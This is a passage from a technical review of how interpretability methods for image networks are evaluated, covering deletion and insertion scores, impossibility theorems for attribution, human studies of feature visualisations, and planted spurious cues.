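where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.50, while two unrelated maps get about 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that outputs pure noise would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

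Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to a face or a hat and weakly to the surface of a lake, and strong activations tend to dominate the output even when the layers above them have random weights. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least three times as large, and that group contributes positively to a neuron with random weights. A theorem in the paper shows that the weaker group then has at most about a 10 per cent chance of contributing more. Binder and colleagues also scrambled one layer of a network with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. The network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

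Several of these researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that do badly on the test, but their mathematical argument doesn't depend on that. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling changes a heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because a heatmap that stays the same after every layer has been given random weights can't be evidence of what the network learned, but one that changes may still be wrong.

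### How deletion and insertion scores work

Deletion and insertion tests change the image rather than the network. For a photograph that a network labels "Labrador", the deletion score takes five steps to compute.

1. Rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Record the probability that the network gives to "Labrador".
3. Replace the most important patch with something meant to carry no information, such as black or a blurred copy, and record the probability again.
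4. Continue down the ranking until the whole image has gone.
5. Average the recorded probabilities. This average approximates the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image removed.

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. Insertion starts from the blank image and restores the most important patches first, so a high score is good. In an invented example, the heatmap ranks a photograph's four patches in the order ear, snout, fur, grass.

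| Patches changed so far | Deletion: probability of "Labrador" | Insertion: probability of "Labrador" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ear | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ear and snout | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ear, snout and fur | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.64 |

A heatmap with the opposite ranking would get 0.64 for deletion and 0.34 for insertion, so the first heatmap does better here. The scores depend only on the order of the patches, so multiplying the ear's attribution by ten wouldn't change them. They can also fail to distinguish good rankings from bad ones when inputs are redundant. For example, if the network computes min(1, a + b) and both inputs start at 1, deleting them one at a time gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0 in either order.

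These scores rest on interventions, but researchers can't remove a patch from a photograph without putting something in its place, so they have to choose what to put there.

### The replacement for a deleted pixel

This decision can determine which heatmap performs better, even for a linear function such as 3a + b. If a = 1 and b = 5, the score is 8. The gradient ranks a first, because a's weight is 3 and b's is 1. Input times gradient ranks b first, because b contributes 5 to the score and a contributes 3.

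| Order of deletion | Score when deletion sets a patch to zero | Score when deletion darkens a patch by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 5, 4 |
| b, then a | 8, 3, 0 | 8, 7, 4 |

Input times gradient is the better method when patches are set to zero, and the gradient is better when they are darkened. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models in general. When deletion means setting inputs to zero, the best methods include integrated gradients and input times gradient. When it means adding random noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

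They found similar instability in a real network, ResNet-50. They calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, filling the deleted areas with replacements such as noise, a single colour, the local average and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. A researcher could therefore also fit a result after the fact by choosing the replacement that favours a particular method.

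Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. They measured how unnatural each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts with an image made only of filler, so a heatmap's score depends mainly on how soon it returns the network to familiar input.

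Whatever replaces the deleted pixels should remove information without making the image look strange, and no existing replacement did both well. Black and grey are not neutral inputs to a network, which confidently assigned classes to most of the images in which every pixel had been replaced. Filling the gap with a generative model keeps the image natural but can restore the deleted evidence. For example, if a network recognises huskies by snow, the generator will replace deleted snow with more snow.

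Picard and colleagues propose using feature visualisation to make the replacement pixels. They optimise an image to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, while matching the range of spatial frequencies in real photographs. The resulting image removed more information than the fixed replacements did for the same degree of strangeness. However, each network needs its own image, and they acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best one.

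### Scores for a breast MRI classifier

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined the same choice in a medical setting, using a network that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The network is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. This allows a cleaner form of deletion, attention masking, which leaves the deleted patch out of the network's calculations.

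The table gives deletion scores on the 116 test scans for a random ranking and three of the attribution methods. Lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention from all layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
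| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random, with HiResCAM slightly worse, but with attention masking all three were clearly better than random. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the first few patches probably disrupted the network whatever they covered. Someone who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these heatmaps was any good.

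Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the best-scoring method changed from one replacement to another. The evidence for this is weaker, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout never differed by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals always overlapped. The difference between black patches and attention masking, however, is much larger than the uncertainty.

Heatmaps also differ in whether they explain one class or the prediction as a whole. Maps of attention alone are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from targeting a specific class. However, the averaged version also used absolute gradients, which may account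 for some of the change. The network classified only 57 per cent of test scans correctly. An explanation can be faithful to a poor classifier, as the researchers point out, but the rankings might differ for a better one.

### Heatmaps trained to score well

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network to draw heatmaps that score well on the standard deletion and insertion tests. For each of 10,000 training photographs, their method, Ra-NEM, keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the original classifier gives to its original label.

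On 1,000 other photographs, Ra-NEM had the highest average score, measured as insertion minus deletion, across four classifiers. It scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which estimates importance by covering random parts of the image many times. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. It also did well on measures it hadn't been trained for. Its heatmaps changed little when the researchers added slight noise to the image, and they passed a version of the scrambling test, with a correlation of only 0.051 between the maps before and after scrambling.

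Because Ra-NEM draws each heatmap without seeing the score for that photograph, its success on new images is an achievement. But its heatmaps may not be more faithful in every respect, because the training used the same kinds of replacement as the evaluation. On one classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when the evaluation replaced pixels with zeros and 0.261 when it used blur. It still beat RISE and integrated gradients with both, though the size of its lead depended on the replacement.

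### The right output by another route

An optimiser can also raise the insertion score in ways largely unrelated to the original decision. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) optimised a separate heatmap for each photograph, solely for a high insertion score. On ResNet-50 the score reached 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. The heatmaps were scattered fragments, and their deletion scores were worse than Grad-CAM's.

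Zhang and McMillan suspected that the fragments made the network reach the same label through different internal features, which they call pathway rerouting. To check, they looked for the channels that had originally supported the label.

1. Give the network the original photograph and ablate the channel in the last convolutional block whose removal lowers the label's probability most.
2. Keep ablating channels in this way until the probability falls below half its original value.
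3. With these channels still ablated, calculate the heatmap's insertion score again and divide it by the ordinary insertion score.

If the insertion score is normally 0.50 and falls to 0.20 with the channels ablated, the ratio is 0.4. A high ratio means that the network can assign the label to the altered images without the channels that produced it for the photograph. The ratio for the optimised heatmaps was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50, while for the established methods it was between 0.36 and 0.46. Ablating the same number of random channels barely lowered any method's score, so the drop for the established methods was not just the result of general damage to the network.

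The researchers also ran their optimiser on an all-black image to try to produce a chosen label. It succeeded for at least 92.8 per cent of labels on each convolutional network they tried. The image contained no object to reveal, so the optimiser must have drawn a pattern that triggered the label. These patterns resemble those feature visualisation produces without regularisation. A scrambling test would probably not expose them, because a pattern that exploits a network's weights will change when the weights do.

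To fix this, Zhang and McMillan block any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. On ResNet-50, this reduced the ratio to 0.42 and the insertion score to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's. The black image then produced the chosen label only 0.1 per cent of the time.

The ratio also has limitations. Setting channels to zero can put a network into a state it would never reach normally, and no particular value marks the point at which a heatmap becomes unfaithful. On a transformer, where the researchers masked patches instead of channels, the unrestricted optimiser scored 0.453 and two established methods scored slightly higher. Training on many photographs, and on deletion as well as insertion, may protect Ra-NEM from rerouting, but Møller and colleagues don't report a comparable test of it.

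### Every connection in a model of a fly's visual system

Attribution can also estimate how much the connections inside a network contribute to its output, and in a small enough network a researcher can check every estimate. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) did this for flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion from a film. The model's wiring follows the fly's anatomy and has 604 classes of connection, each containing all the synapses from one type of cell to another. Dhawan intervened on each class in turn and measured the change in the output, for ten trained versions of the model and two kinds of moving pattern.

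As with deleting pixels, the result of removing a connection depends on what replaces it. Suppose that when the scene moves to the right, the current in one connection rises from 10 to 12 and the current in another rises from 0 to 5. Setting both currents to zero during that movement removes 12 from the first and 5 from the second. Replacing each current with its average during films of other movements removes only 2 from the first but still removes 5 from the second. The second connection therefore matters more for detecting movement to the right, although the first matters more for whether the model works at all.

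Dhawan tested integrated gradients and a faster method called edge attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the change an intervention would make to a connection. The results below are for the faster method. The third column shows the correlation between the estimated and measured rankings of all 604 classes. The fourth shows the chance that the estimates rank a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it.

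| Attribution calculated for | Measured intervention | Correlation of rankings | Top 20 above the rest | Share of top 20 identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | Setting to zero | 0.89 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Setting to zero | Average from other films | 0.13 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Average from other films | Average from other films | 0.87 | 0.970 | 66% |

The method picked out important connections well even when the interventions didn't match, but the estimated effects as a whole were useful only for the intervention they were calculated for. Matching mattered even for connections with larger effects, which are easier to rank. Among those in the true top 100 for at least one model or pattern, matching the intervention raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.78. Integrated gradients had the same weakness, and even when matched to the average from other films it reached only 0.57 for one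 pattern and 0.39 for the other.

Connections work in combination, so even a perfect list of their individual effects would not have explained how the model works. In min(1, a + b), for example, setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged if both were 1. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, ablated the rest and checked whether the model still gave roughly the right answer for at least six of eight films. The model typically needed 320 of the 604 classes, even when Dhawan ranked them by measured effect.

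When Dhawan replaced the ablated connections' currents with their averages from the same film, a search found much smaller circuits. Sets of about 4.5 connections seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 cases, but only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had carried information about the film into the model, so the small circuits didn't have to process the film themselves. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would have wrongly reported a very simple mechanism.

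### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The evidence so far comes from particular networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, as before, if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function when the function being explained is a sum of separate functions of each input. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over different combinations of the others.

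When f has a single input, completeness alone causes the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes in between.

| Function | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising | 1 | output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 and keeps falling | 1 | output falls |
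| Falls from 0 to −1 at the halfway point, then climbs back to 0 and keeps climbing | 0 | output rises |

A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the input raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from attribution values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

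The theorem makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary over a range around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the part of that range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary ReLU networks can do. Under these conditions, take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. For every rule that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone,

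specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can achieve a better trade-off between the two.

Both quantities describe the worst case over all allowed models, and training may rarely produce those worst-case models. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for an unknown model, but doesn't prove that integrated gradients usually fails. To study more typical behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients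 and two other local methods often did better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image result is less damaging to heatmaps than it sounds, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. Few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel. They usually want to know whether an ear or a watermark mattered. The theorem does extend to groups of features, but these experiments didn't test groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves that attribution to whole groups can succeed for those functions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

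Some methods remain reliable despite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it, while complete and linear methods still offer no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that rerun the model on altered inputs, as all the interventions described so far do.

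Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take. Suppose the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, and the user wants to know whether it moves by more than ε when one feature changes by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect an effect 92 per cent of the time. If ten pixels of a watermark can all change at once, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to cover the combinations. A user who can say which change matters, such as painting over the whole watermark, needs only one run.

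## Feature pictures tested against natural images and human predictions

Tests of attribution don't examine the other half of the Labrador explanation, the pictures used to name the channels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked whether a network processes optimised pictures in the same way as photographs. Three earlier studies tested whether the pictures help people predict what a channel will do. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all four papers, so most of this evidence comes from one research group.

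### Do pictures and photographs activate the same channels?

A picture that explains how a network recognises cats should activate roughly the same channels as photographs of cats. If the network has channels for paws and whiskers in its middle layers, the picture should activate those as well as the "cat" unit at the end. A picture that activates the "cat" unit through different channels, like the heatmaps that Zhang and McMillan optimised for insertion, shows something the network can respond to, but not what it responds to in photographs.

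Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception V1, using pictures of units in its last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, so there is no doubt about what it should respond to. They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each. Then they compared the activations that pairs of images produced in each layer, using a rank correlation, which is high when the same activations are strongest for both images. They averaged this similarity for three kinds of pair:

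- two photographs of the same class (S_same)
- two photographs of different classes (S_different)
- a picture of a class and a photograph of that class (S_picture)

Finally, they put the third average on a scale set by the other two:

(S_picture − S_different) / (S_same − S_different).

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.30, a cat and an aeroplane photograph 0.10, and a cat picture and a cat photograph 0.12. The result is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do.

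The value was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers. In these layers, the activations for a cat photograph resembled those for a picture of the "cat" unit about as much as those for a photograph of a flower or a pizza. The value rose in the last third. Some rise there is unavoidable, since the optimiser made each picture to activate a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

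Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a good picture might differ from photographs in its edges and colours, and that these differences would matter most in the early layers. But the low values extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a picture of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

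The scale somewhat underrates feature pictures. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because they show blue sky, so a picture without the sky would score below 1 even if it showed exactly what the network responds to in an aeroplane. Leaving out such incidental content is supposed to be the advantage of optimisation. The missing sky could explain a score of 0.6, but hardly one near 0, because the aeroplane itself should add to the similarity.

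A reviewer suggested that the pictures might fail because they look unlike the training photographs. The researchers recalculated the two reference values with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the pictures resembled ImageNet photographs. This shows that an unfamiliar subject alone does not disrupt the network's processing. However, both photographs in each pair came from the same collection, whereas the original test compared a picture with a photograph. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been closer to the original test.

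The result also applies only to units for whole classes. Nobody can run quite the same test on a floppy-ear channel in a middle layer, because there is no agreed set of photographs it should respond to. A picture that passes the test can still mislead. If a unit responds to grass, a picture of realistic cows on grass would pass but suggest that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs.

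Someone with access to a network can also alter it to change its feature pictures with little effect on its accuracy, as Geirhos and colleagues and *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* both report. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the pictures alone.

### What a function's peak says about its other values

A better optimiser might produce pictures that the network processes more like photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem about the limits of even a perfect one. Their theorem assumes that the optimiser finds the exact inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and reports those inputs and their activations. The user must then predict the unit's activation for another input.

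If activations range from 0 to 1, a user who ignores the pictures and always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no way of using the peak and the trough guarantees a smaller maximum error.

Two functions of a single input, both made of straight lines, show why. The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1. The second reaches 1 when the input is 0.5 and stays there.

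| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that rises late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Function that rises early | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An optimiser can report the same result for both functions, with the lowest activation at an input of 0 and the highest at an input of 1. (Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make each peak and trough unique and hardly change the numbers.) At an input of 0.5, one function gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any guess must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing in advance that the activation never falls as the input increases wouldn't help, because that is true of both functions.

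Among the types of function the researchers considered, the peak and trough guarantee correct predictions only for constants and for straight lines with a single input. A second input breaks the guarantee. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the functions a and 1 − b can both have their lowest value at (0, 1) and their highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Knowing that a function is convex, or bowl-shaped, helps a little, but the error can still be a quarter of the range. Knowing a tight enough limit on how steeply the function can change can show which extreme is nearer. The researchers also note that a suitable penalty in the optimisation might make linear functions recoverable.

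This is a worst-case theorem. For nearly every function there is another with the same peak and trough whose output the user would predict wrongly, but training may rarely produce that second function. The theorem also counts a user as failing after a bad prediction for a single input, even if all the others were good. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks do so.

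The researchers say the theorem also applies to dataset examples, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ elsewhere. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised pictures. If photographs prove more useful, the reason must lie in real networks or in the people looking at the images.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues started from photographs that strongly activated 84 units of Inception V1 and measured how sharply the optimiser changed direction as it altered the photographs. People had tended to find units easier to interpret when these changes were smaller, with a correlation of −0.36. But this held only for the first few of 512 optimisation steps, and a second measure of straightness had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers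 examined many different step counts before emphasising the early steps, so the result needs repeating on new units. They report both measures and call the evidence very preliminary.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Experiments can test whether pictures help people predict what activates a channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1 and nine that weakly activated it. The images were either photographs or optimised pictures made by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

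In the first experiment, with ten people, participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised pictures and 92 per cent with photographs. Without either, they were close to guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent against 91. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others.

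So the pictures contain information, but less than the photographs the researchers included as a simple baseline. Showing fewer images reduced accuracy for both. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants were right about 65 per cent of the time with a picture and 73 per cent with a photograph. These lower figures may be more relevant to semantic dictionaries, which show one picture for each channel.

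The experiment also tested whether published pictures look informative because researchers choose the best ones. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels selected for being easy to interpret than for channels selected at random, but the difference wasn't significant. This counts against selection as the main problem, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the pictures were. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

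Photographs may have had an advantage in this task because participants had to make predictions about photographs, so they could match overall scenes without identifying what the channel detected. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will mostly show whole dogs, and someone who concludes that it detects dogs will usually choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that explanations are meant to help people understand how a network responds to natural images. That defence is fair if the aim is to predict activations on ordinary photographs, but less convincing if the aim is to find out which part of the photograph caused the activation, the kind of question optimised pictures are meant to answer.

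### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a follow-up experiment. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square patch, placed where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Both copies showed the same scene, so recognising it didn't help.

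The researchers collected answers from 50 people in each of five groups. One group saw nine optimised pictures, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs blurred except for the part that most affected the channel. The last group saw no reference images.

| What people saw | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
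| No reference images | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Pictures and photographs together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Partly blurred photographs | not tested | 66–67% |

People without references did better than guessing because the covered copies gave clues. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch hid more uniform pixels, such as plain sky. With reference images of any kind, people were only about four percentage points more accurate than these simple rules.

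Optimised pictures no longer did worse than photographs, which suggests that some of the photographs' earlier advantage came from matching whole scenes. But the optimised pictures didn't do better either, and they should have if they separate the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them.

The similar scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Even the blurred photographs, which practically pointed to the important feature, didn't help more than the other reference images. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. In some photographs the two patches had nearly the same effect on the channel, and people generally did better when the difference was larger. An easier version might have revealed differences between the kinds of reference image. Still, the test shows that people with the usual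 pictures could not reliably predict the effect of a simple intervention on the average channel.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used Inception V1, which is small by current standards. A larger network might be easier to understand because it has more channels, so each could have a single clear meaning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by repeating the first task on nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights (Inception V1) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 channels and other units, and about 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks.

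Neither a larger network nor more training data made the units easier to interpret. People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network when they had photographs as references, and none of the newer networks did better than Inception V1. People were less accurate with optimised pictures for every network on which the researchers tested them. The researchers left vision transformers out of this test because they knew of no generally accepted way to make optimised pictures for them.

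The 2023 team acknowledges a weakness in its comparison of pictures. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen the method's settings to suit Inception V1, and other networks might need different ones. The team therefore used an automatic procedure to choose the number of optimisation steps and how strongly to make the pictures differ from one another. This avoids hand-picking settings that favour one network, but doesn't guarantee the best pictures for each. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to images got much better results with pictures than the ordinary version, though still worse than with photographs.

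The more serious result came when the researchers tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Until then, participants had chosen between photographs from the very ends of a unit's range. On the changed task, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and fell close to guessing with optimised pictures.

This resembles the theorem about peaks, but it concerns networks that people actually use. Most photographs activate a channel much less than its top 1 per cent do. An explanation of a single decision often involves these ordinary activations, and the pictures seem to help little in interpreting them. If the floppy-ear channel was only moderately active on the puppy, a picture of what activates it most is weak evidence that it was responding to an ear.

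Dreyer and colleagues, by contrast, found that interpretability by their computed measures varies a great deal among common networks, and is usually lower for vision transformers and for smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Their method, SemanticLens, counts a unit as clear when its strongest examples look alike, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could use examples to predict activations. Examples can look alike because they share several features, leaving people unsure which one the unit detects.

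### Pictures for exploring and pictures for confirming

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that people would need to combine feature visualisation with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers always look at dataset examples alongside the optimised pictures. They advise using the pictures to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

In the covering experiment, people who saw both feature pictures and natural images predicted no better than people who saw only one kind, so it offers little evidence that combining them improves predictions. But comparing them can still expose a mistake. For example, one channel's dataset examples included a fur-coloured spoon, which didn't fit the idea that the channel detected dogs' heads. Similarly, photographs chosen by activation suggested a different description of the watermark channel from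 those chosen by relevance.

A picture also doesn't need to be as accurate for exploration as for confirmation. The icon that looked like baseball stitching only had to suggest an experiment worth trying. The experiment with the whale then provided evidence that didn't depend on the icon's accuracy. Someone who names a channel from its picture without testing the name is using the picture as confirmation, and the human experiments give little support for that.

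### How newer visualisation methods test their pictures

Researchers have continued to improve the pictures, and some now test them on people. The most extensive tests are in *VITAL*, in which Görgün, Schiele and Fischer introduced pictures designed to produce the same distribution of activations as real images. They repeated the covering task with 42 people, using four class units and nine randomly chosen units from inside a ResNet-50. For the inner units, people were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the 2017 method. MACO, which dates from 2023, keeps the balance of spatial frequencies typical of photographs.

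Even the 2017 method scored far above the 67 per cent in the original experiment, so the items were probably easier. The comparison included neither photographs nor a group without references, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the pictures. VITAL may well be better than the older methods, but the comparison covered only nine units, and beating other optimised pictures is a lower standard than beating photographs.

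In a separate study, 58 people did three tasks. They rated how well a picture matched a given class name, rated how well it matched images that strongly activated a unit, and described a picture in their own words without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three. Görgün and colleagues recognise that the first task tells people the answer. The second also favours VITAL, because the method builds its pictures of inner units from image patches that strongly activate them. The third is the most convincing, because people had no answer to fit the picture to. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL's pictures than for those of the other methods.

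The researchers also checked how networks classify the pictures. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21 per cent of the 2017 method's class pictures, although these were optimised to raise that class's score. It assigned the intended class to 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, recognised the class in 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 7 per cent of the 2017 method's and 69 per cent of real photographs. This is good evidence that VITAL's pictures are recognisable, but not that they show which features ResNet-50 uses.

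VITAL's nearest equivalent to Geirhos and colleagues' check is a map of activations in the second-to-last layer. On this map, VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds fell among photographs of the same breeds, while the 2017 method's pictures clustered far from any photograph. VITAL should also do well in earlier layers, but partly because its optimiser matches activations there. A stricter test would match activations in some layers and measure similarity in the others.

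*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces EnergyDPS and tests it on 100 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Four people and two AI models saw four pictures of each feature without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO and another method, DiffExplainer, with the human raters and with both AI models.

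Random selection and hidden method names prevent two obvious kinds of favouritism. The study also measured how closely the raters' descriptions agreed. But raters can agree on a wrong description, such as "cow" for a grass feature whose pictures all contain cows. The raters didn't have to predict when the feature would be active, so the scores measure how clear the pictures are rather than how faithful.

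*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images, and evaluates the results only by inspection, on the grounds that there is no accepted measure of human interpretability. It follows the advice to combine methods by showing each feature's pictures beside dataset examples and the results of steering, which strengthens or weakens the feature while the network generates an image. If the pictures suggest a style of painting, steering should make that style more or less pronounced. This test can show that a description is wrong, but the evidence would be stronger if people wrote down their predictions from the pictures before they saw the steered images.

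## Looking for flaws planted in a network

People who judge a heatmap or a feature picture usually know what the network decided, and often have an idea of why. Researchers can remove this advantage by training a flaw into a network and giving the network to an analyst who doesn't know what the flaw is. The analyst then can't adjust a method's settings or a channel's name to suit the right answer, which was fixed in advance. The researchers can check the explanation against the flaw they planted, rather than judge whether it looks sensible.

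In this test, researchers must confirm that the network relies on the planted flaw, and the analyst must not know what to look for. Many studies meet only the first requirement. In the black-border study, for example, participants knew that the question was about a border.

### Spurious cues, known and unknown

A spurious cue accompanies a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the label's meaning. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted one by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, then showed it backgrounds with no animal. It gave the label that went with the background 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the cue.

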